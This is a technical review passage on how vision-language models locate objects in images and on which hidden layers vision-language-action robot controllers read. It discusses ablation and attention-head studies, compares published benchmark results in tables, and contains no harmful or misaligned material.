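### How patches mark out a box

To write a bounding box, a model needs some way to tell where the object ends. In their CVPR paper *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) investigated this in two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL-3.5-8B, using 2,248 objects in COCO photographs. To exclude objects that a model could guess from the scene, they painted each object out of a copy of its photograph and kept only those that all three models detected in the original and none detected in the copy.

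They replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token, as in the earlier experiments on naming objects, and measured two scores. The box score is the share of boxes that reach a given IoU, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The naming score is the share of objects the model included when listing what was in the image.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B: box (%) | Naming (%) | InternVL-3.5-8B: box (%) | Naming (%) |
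|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object without its outer ring | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Whole object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object and adjacent patches | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest attribution, similar number to the object | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random, similar number to the object | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

Removing the visual tokens in an object's interior had little effect on the bounding boxes, but also removing the outer ring ruined most of them. This is partly because small objects have little interior. In LLaVA, an object covered about 8% of the visual tokens on average, and its interior only 3%.

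Two further tests changed the arrangement of the tokens. In one, the researchers copied randomly chosen object tokens into the surrounding ring of patches, so that an eye might appear below a mouth. The predicted box grew to include the new ring, and grew again when they added a second one. In the other, they shuffled the tokens inside the object. The box score of LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed at 35.3%, but fell to 1.9% when they shuffled every token in the image. The model could still name the object after either kind of shuffling.

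Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this containerization, meaning that the model draws a box around the tokens that belong to the object, largely regardless of how they are arranged inside it. That describes LLaVA well, but shuffling the tokens inside the object cut InternVL's box score from 72.6% to 37.7%. InternVL did not need the object's interior, so it may be relying on tokens at the edge that record where the object stops. Shuffling moves those tokens inside and puts others in their place. LLaVA's boxes are less accurate even without shuffling, and may depend less on detail at the edge.

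InternVL also receives each picture twice, as a small version of the whole image and as a set of enlarged tiles. Removing the object from the small version lowered the box score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when it was removed from the tiles. For naming, the losses were closer, at 9.5 points for the small version and 6.6 for the tiles. The model seems to get an object's position mainly from the small version of the whole image.

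### Which layers and heads carry the position

To draw a box around the right patches, the language model also needs each patch's position in the grid. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each patch's row and column from its state. Accuracy was high early in the vision encoder but low by its end, except for the four corners. It rose again inside the language model, peaking at layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL. The language model receives the patches in a fixed order, so it needs only the row length to work out each patch's position. The researchers suggest that the corners supply that length.

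*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) decoded the coordinates of objects plotted in charts perfectly from the vision encoders. Accuracy fell sharply in LLaVA-OneVision's language model but stayed fairly high in InternVL3's. This seems to be the opposite of the earlier study's result, but that study decoded a token's original place in the grid rather than an object's position in the picture.

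A model may not use a position that can be decoded from its layers, so Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's patches, four layers at a time. Box scores fell most when they did this in the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA and the middle-to-late layers of InternVL. In LLaVA, these were roughly the layers where patch positions were easiest to decode. InternVL's positions were easiest to decode in much earlier layers than these, so the best layer for a position probe was a poor guide to where that model used the object.

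They then looked for individual attention heads with causal mediation analysis, a form of activation patching. For 50 images, they ran the model on the photograph and on the copy without the object, and copied one head's output at the prompt positions from the first run into the second. They measured perplexity, $P$, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability:

$$\text{mediation fraction} = \frac{P_{\text{absent}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{absent}} - P_{\text{present}}}$$

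This score is 1 for a full effect and 0 for none, like the restoration score of Salazar and colleagues. Most heads scored near zero, and the important ones were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Switching off the highest-scoring heads made the boxes much worse than switching off the same number of low-scoring ones, which is good evidence that the model depends on them. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found a few heads whose attention consistently marks the object a phrase refers to, accurately enough to produce boxes without training.

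The researchers conclude that largely separate heads name and locate objects, because the top ten heads for each task had only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. But the top 50 for each task had 20 in common in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three. This overlap could partly explain why switching off the naming heads also makes the model's bounding boxes worse. The researchers take that effect as a sign that the model first identifies the object and then locates it.

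The mediation test also can't separate the two steps cleanly, because the object is present in one image and missing from the other. A head that carries only the information that a dog is present could make the correct box more likely by directing later layers to the right patches. Moving the object instead of removing it would test position directly. Shi, Yu and Yang did this in their image-swapping experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found the largest effect at layer 18 of 28.

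### Choosing a layer to find evidence

To locate the evidence for an answer, engineers have to choose a layer and a way of reading it. For their system SIEVE, Shi, Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models to request another look at part of an image while reasoning (*Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, 2026). SIEVE selects the words that most influence the next token, finds the image patches whose states are most similar to theirs, and inserts those patches' vectors into the model's reasoning. It compares states averaged over the middle layers, a choice based partly on Skean and colleagues' results on text.

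The researchers checked this choice on 300 COCO images with Qwen3-VL-4B. The selected region hit the right object most often in the middle layers. Early layers gave noisy matches, and the researchers think late layers are too specialised in predicting the output. The test counted any overlap with the true box as a hit, so it shows which layers locate objects roughly but not which give the best boundaries.

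SIEVE's benchmark scores don't show how the choice of layer affects results either, because none of the reported comparisons changed the layer. On V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, SIEVE raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 78.0% to 85.9%, but ordinary reinforcement learning without retrieved patches reached 85.3%. The retrieved patches made more difference on a test of real-world scenes, where SIEVE raised the score from 46.0% to 54.0%, compared with 48.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

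Other work that compares hidden states has found similar results at similar depths. Nguyen and colleagues found that the similarity between an object's word and its best-matching patches separated real objects from invented ones most clearly in the early and middle layers. Measuring attention can give a different result. Raghu and Pandev found that attention matched the evidence best in layers 0 to 5 of two other Qwen3-VL models.

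The two readings can disagree because attention doesn't require a word and its patch to have similar states. For a word's state $h_s$ and a patch's state $h_t$, the two scores are

$$\text{similarity} = \cos(h_s, h_t), \qquad \text{attention score} \propto (W_Q h_s)\cdot(W_K h_t)$$

Suppose the word "dog" has the state $(1,0)$, a patch of dog has $(0,1)$ and a patch of grass has $(1,0)$. Cosine similarity matches the word to the grass patch. An attention head whose matrix $W_Q$ swaps the two entries, and whose $W_K$ leaves them unchanged, matches it to the dog patch. Similarity therefore works best where words and patches share a format. Attention works best where a head matches words to the objects they name, but averaging over all the heads in a layer can hide the few that do this.

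Training also changes which layer is best for locating objects. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents ConCor-1, which matches every phrase in a caption to the object it describes. It adds 385 trained vectors, called bridge tokens, after the image and text in the 24-layer model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Small output networks, called prediction heads, use each bridge token's final state to mark one group of words and one image region. When the researchers predicted from the bridge tokens' attention instead, lower layers were nearly useless and accuracy improved with depth. The trained prediction heads did much better than attention from any layer.

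The clearest comparison is of attention from the caption's own words to the image. The researchers selected the most-attended patches, as many as the true region contained, and measured their IoU with that region. They compared the original model, a version fine-tuned to write the matching words and outlines as text, and ConCor-1.

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
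| Original Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned to write outlines | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| ConCor-1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Every row uses the same starting model and measurement, but the best layer shifts from the middle to layer 8 and then to layer 20. In the version that writes outlines, attention in the later layers became less accurate than in the original, which would be consistent with next-token training specialising those layers. ConCor-1 is instead trained so that its final states match words to regions. It also lets image positions attend to the text in some layers, so the training objective may not be the only cause.

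The usual loss ignores the last layer's patch states, but this kind of training makes them useful because ConCor-1's prediction heads take them as direct input. In a shorter training run, Zhang and colleagues compared these states with features from the vision encoder. The last-layer states were slightly better for matching words to regions (F1 of 52.5 against 51.8), while the encoder's features gave slightly more accurate outlines (average IoU of 62.7% against 61.4%).

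## Choosing which layer to feed to a robot controller

A vision-language model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the spoon and place it on the cup", and a separate action network reads its hidden states and outputs movements. Together they form a vision-language-action model. To compare layers, researchers can change which one supplies the hidden states, retrain the system and count how often the robot completes its tasks.

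### How an action network reads a language model

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, reads a middle layer. Its vision-language model, Eagle-2, turns each camera frame into 64 visual tokens and processes them together with the instruction. The action network starts from random numbers and refines them in four steps into a sequence of 16 movements. Some of its layers use cross-attention, which is ordinary attention except that the keys and values come from another network. Leaving out the separate heads, the update is

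$$a \leftarrow a + \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(aW_Q)(H^{\ell}W_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)H^{\ell}W_V$$

Here $a$ holds the action network's own vectors, $H^{\ell}$ holds the vision-language model's hidden states at layer $\ell$, and $d$ is the length of a query vector.

GR00T N1 feeds its controller the output of layer 12 of its vision-language model. Its developers found that a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than the last one. Inference is faster because the layers above the chosen one don't need to run. The developers also kept the language model frozen during robot training, so its last layers remained as they were after training on images and text.

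GR00T N1 uses *raw states*, which are the hidden states at the positions of the image and the instruction. Other systems add *learned query tokens* to the sequence. These are extra vectors that don't represent any word or patch, and they are trained to collect information useful to the action network. Query tokens placed after the image and the instruction can draw on both, whereas raw image states can't draw on the instruction when the image comes first, as it usually does.

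Layer depth means something different for raw image states and query tokens. A raw image state already holds the vision encoder's output at layer 0, while a query token, like the last position, starts with no information about the scene.

### Middle layers for raw states, late layers for queries

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the two most directly in *VLA-Adapter*. They used a small vision-language model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 24 layers and no earlier training on robot data. By default, they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the existing weights. Their action network also has 24 layers. In the single-layer conditions, all of these read the same layer of the language model. In the all-layer conditions, each read the language model layer at its own depth.

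The tests used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks that each require a robot arm to complete several steps. The robot attempted each task 50 times, and the table gives the percentage of successes.

| Layer read | Depth | Raw states | 64 query tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| 5 | 21% | 86.6 | – |
| 9 | 38% | 89.8 | – |
| 13 | 54% | 88.4 | 76.6 |
| 17 | 71% | 84.4 | 86.8 |
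| 21 | 88% | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| 23 | 96% | – | 89.6 |
| 24 | 100% | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| All | – | 90.6 | 92.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that middle layers are best for raw states because they keep more multimodal detail, and that deep layers are best for queries because the queries have gathered that detail over more layers. Using all layers together beat every single layer for both raw states and queries, but for raw states the margin over layer 9 was only 0.8 points, or four attempts.

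The advantage of the middle layers is narrower than the averages suggest. Layer 9 beat layer 24 by 20 successes in 500 attempts, and two tasks account for the whole difference. On task 7 the scores were 90% and 64%, and on task 9 they were 74% and 56%. Over the other eight tasks, layer 24 was slightly ahead, at 92.3% to 91.8%. (Three of the raw averages also differ by up to 1.4 points from the mean of their ten task scores, but layer 9 remains the best single layer.)

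The query results also depend heavily on two tasks. Queries from layer 1 succeeded in only 28% and 50% of attempts at the first two tasks, but they averaged 88.0% on the other eight, compared with 90.3% for queries from layer 24. So even a shallow query can work for most of these tasks.

The final system reads both kinds of state at every layer, and learns how strongly to use the raw ones:

$$\hat{a} = \big[\tanh(g)\,\mathrm{CA}(a, H_{\text{raw}}^{\ell}),\ \mathrm{CA}(a, H_{\text{query}}^{\ell}),\ \mathrm{SA}(a)\big]$$

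CA is cross-attention, SA is attention among the action network's own vectors, and $g$ is a learned number that starts at zero. The query part also receives the robot's own state. This version reached 95.0% success. When the researchers fixed both kinds of state at full strength, success fell to 91.4%, below the 92.6% for queries alone. So the raw states helped only when training set how much of them entered the action network.

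### Robot data and the last layer

*ABot-M0* (2026), from the AMAP CV Lab, reports that the last layer works best. Its vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, has 36 layers. The researchers first trained this model to output actions as tokens, using more than six million recorded robot movements, and then fine-tuned it together with a 16-layer action network. They trained on LIBERO and tested on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes in seven ways, including camera position, lighting and the wording of the instruction.

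| Layers read | Raw states | Query tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 71.0 | 70.0 | – |
| One at about 70% depth | 69.0 | 68.3 | – |
| Last 16 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 63.8 |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. In *VLA-Adapter*, raw states from layer 17, at 71% depth, also did worse than those from the last layer (84.4% against 85.8%). Its best raw layers were at 38% and 54% depth. *ABot-M0* tested nothing that shallow, and even its combination of 16 layers begins at 58% depth. Its results are good evidence against reading a layer at 70% depth in that system, but they don't show whether a layer at 40% would have done better.

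The last layer's lead also depends on what changed. It was largest when the robot changed, with 63.7% against the intermediate layer's 49.9%. The intermediate layer did better with changed lighting (92.7% against 90.8%), image noise (64.3% against 60.6%) and reworded instructions (88.7% against 85.9%). The overall gap is small, at two points, and an unrelated change, predicting ten movements at a time instead of eight, raised the total from 71.0% to 72.4%.

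*ABot-M0* suggests that robot pre-training taught the deeper layers to represent actions, so the last layer needs no help from queries or earlier layers. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison without that pre-training, but Wang and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. They compared their full system with OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier method that reads the last layer, using three language models.

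| Vision-language model | Robot pre-training | OpenVLA-OFT | VLA-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | No | 85.8 | 95.0 |
| Based on Llama 2 7B | No | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| OpenVLA-7B | Yes | 94.5 | 95.4 |

Reading the last layer lowered the score by 8 or 9 points without robot pre-training and by less than one point with it. The two methods differ in more than the layers they read, and a score of 94.5% leaves little room for improvement. Still, we would expect this pattern if robot data makes the last layer suitable for control.

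### Freezing the backbone

A better test of this idea is to compare the same layers with a frozen and a fine-tuned backbone (the vision-language model without its action network). *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with NEO-VLA, whose 40-layer backbone has no separate vision encoder. A small convolutional network converts each 32 × 32 pixel patch into a token, and the language model does the rest of the visual processing.

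Each layer of the action network reads the keys and values from one backbone layer. The researchers varied which backbone layers the action network read, and counted successes in 2,000 attempts across the four sets of LIBERO tasks. They number the layers from 0.

| Backbone layers read | Frozen backbone | Fine-tuned backbone |
|---|---|---|
| 0–27 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| 28 layers spread over all 40 | 90.9 | 95.3 |
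| 12–39 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| 0–13 | 93.6 | – |
| 26–39 | 89.6 | – |

With a frozen backbone, layers 0–27 clearly outperformed layers 12–39, by 8.2 points. Fine-tuning reduced that lead to 2.1 points, mostly by improving the late layers. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that fine-tuning can make late layers more useful to a controller. Fan and colleagues favour reading layers spread over the whole backbone after fine-tuning, but this scored only 0.7 points higher than reading layers 0–27, a difference that could be due to chance.

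They caution that the conditions reading only early layers also use a shorter backbone. This probably matters little, because layers above the last one that the action network reads can't influence the movements. The size of the action network is a more serious complication, because it has one layer for each backbone layer it reads. Reading layers 26–39 worked better than reading layers 12–39, so adding earlier layers doesn't always help. Perhaps the smaller action network was easier to train.

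Fan and colleagues also tested which states the action network uses. They replaced the keys and values at one layer at a time with those from a different scene and task. The error in the predicted movement rose most when the replaced layer was between 0 and 10. Random noise of matching size had almost no effect, so the content of those states matters. But early backbone layers feed early layers of the action network, so an error introduced there passes through all the later layers. The replacement also changed the instruction and the robot's position, not just the images. A more specific test hid only the image from the robot's wrist camera, which had its largest effect around layers 6 to 10. Hiding the instruction had its largest effect at layer 0.

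These layer numbers don't transfer directly to a model like LLaVA. NEO-VLA's first layers do work that a vision encoder does in LLaVA, so its layer 8 may correspond to a layer inside LLaVA's encoder. But giving a controller access to the encoder's intermediate layers didn't reproduce the benefit when Fan and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-VL-2B. Success with a frozen backbone fell from 79.5% to 64.9%, and after full fine-tuning it was practically unchanged (90.8% and 90.9%). They conclude that early access helps only if training has put the early states into a form the action network can use.

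### Learning the mixture

Instead of choosing a layer, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *LayerRoute*, let the action network choose a mixture as it computes a movement. Their main version keeps the states of six layers of Qwen3-VL. At each cross-attention layer, a small network called a router compares the current action state $a$ with a summary of each stored layer $V_n$ and calculates the weights:

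$$\alpha_n = \mathrm{softmax}_n\left(\frac{q(a)\cdot k(V_n)}{\sqrt{256}}\right), \qquad \tilde{V} = \sum_{n=1}^{6}\alpha_n V_n$$

The action network then reads $\tilde{V}$. A second module lets the action network reuse its own earlier states. The researchers fine-tuned the whole system, including the vision-language model, and compared several rules for mixing the layers. Every row below includes the second module.

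| Rule for reading the layers | LIBERO average | LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| Original fixed assignment | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Equal weights | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| Shallow layers only | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| Middle layers only | 95.9 | 93.0 |
| Deep layers only | 96.4 | 94.2 |
| Learned weights, ignoring the action state | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Learned weights, using the action state | 98.0 | 95.6 |

Deep layers were the best of the three fixed depths, which fits the other results for fine-tuned backbones, but all three were within half a point of each other on the LIBERO average. The learned mixture did better than any of them. Lu and colleagues report a 7.2-point gain on LIBERO-Long over the original system, which scored 88.4%. Most of that gain came from the second module, which raised the score to 93.8% without the router. The router added another 1.8 points.

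A router with 18 layers to choose from averaged 96.2%, compared with 98.0% for one with six, and Lu and colleagues report that training was less stable with 18. This result and the poor result for 16 layers in *ABot-M0* suggest that the benefit of reading all layers in *VLA-Adapter* depends on how the action network combines them.

The learned weights varied with the task. Tasks that depend on spatial relations put more weight on shallow layers, those that vary the object favoured middle layers, and those that vary the goal favoured deeper ones. It is tempting to read these weights as a map of where each kind of information sits, but they are hard to interpret because each layer adds to the one before. For three layers, the mixture equals

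$$\tilde{V} = V_1 + (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)(V_2-V_1) + \alpha_3(V_3-V_2)$$

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the action network receives all of $V_1$, half of what the model added between the first and second stored layers, and a fifth of what it added after that. The weights mainly determine how much of the later updates to include, so the controller still receives what the shallowest layer computed even when that layer's weight is low.

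### Comparing the systems

The five systems differ in almost everything that could affect the best layer.

| System | Vision-language model | Robot pre-training | Backbone during robot training | Action network | Preferred layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1 | Eagle-2 | Robot data, human videos and synthetic data | Language model frozen | Diffusion transformer | 12 |
| VLA-Adapter | Based on Qwen2.5-0.5B | None | Fine-tuned with LoRA | 24 layers, predicts movements directly | Raw states: 9 of 24. Queries: 24. Best overall: both kinds from all layers |
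| ABot-M0 | Qwen3-VL-4B | Over 6 million recordings | Fully fine-tuned | 16-layer diffusion transformer | Last |
| NEO-VLA | 40 layers, no vision encoder | Open X-Embodiment, 75,000 steps | Frozen or fully fine-tuned | 28 layers in the main comparison, refines random numbers | Frozen: 0–27. Fine-tuned: 0–27 or a spread |
| LayerRoute | Qwen3-VL | None described for the layer comparison | Fully fine-tuned | 36-layer diffusion transformer | Learned mixture of six |

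For a frozen backbone, the evidence favours including early or middle layers. With full fine-tuning, the choice matters less, and the last layer can do as well as a middle one or better. *VLA-Adapter* is only a partial exception. It found an advantage for middle layers on two tasks, but it used LoRA, which usually changes a model less than full fine-tuning does.

If two layers give similar success rates, using the earlier one is faster, but the time saved may be small. On one graphics card, NEO-VLA took 282.5 milliseconds to produce a sequence of movements, including 84.8 milliseconds for its 40 backbone layers. If every layer takes the same time, stopping after 28 would save about 25 milliseconds, or 9% of the total. With two refinement steps in the action network instead of ten, the total would be shorter and the same 25 milliseconds would be 17% of it.

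### What a success rate shows about grounding

A robot that reliably picks up an object in a new place must be using the image, so its movements are grounded in the sense that they follow what the camera shows. Success in a familiar scene is weaker evidence of grounding, because the action network may have learned where the objects usually are.

A controller can score above 95% on LIBERO while making little use of the positions it sees, which is a serious problem for the LIBERO results. NEO-VLA succeeded in 97.4% of attempts on ordinary LIBERO. On LIBERO-Pro, which changes one aspect of the tasks at a time, it still reached 98.0% with reworded instructions and 84.3% with objects that looked different. Its success rate fell to 3.0% when the objects were in different positions and 6.3% when the goal changed. The best of the four other models in that comparison reached 20.8% with moved objects.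 A layer might therefore do well on LIBERO mainly because its states make it easy to recognise which familiar task the robot is facing.

Fine-tuning makes a layer's score harder to interpret as evidence about the original vision-language model. The usual loss does not depend on the last-layer states at the image positions, but if an action network takes them as input and the backbone can change, training adjusts them for control. These changes can be drastic enough that NEO-VLA, after fine-tuning on actions alone, could no longer produce valid text. A high score for the last layer then shows what robot training can turn that layer into, but is little evidence of how much visual detail was accessible there before.

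Even with a frozen backbone, one layer may do better than another for reasons other than the visual information it holds, such as values with a more convenient scale or states that suit the size of the action network. A fairer test of grounding would freeze the backbone, keep the action network the same, and compare layers on scenes with the objects in new positions. *ABot-M0* compared layers on changed scenes, but with a fine-tuned backbone. Fan and colleagues froze the backbone but compared layers only on the ordinary benchmark.
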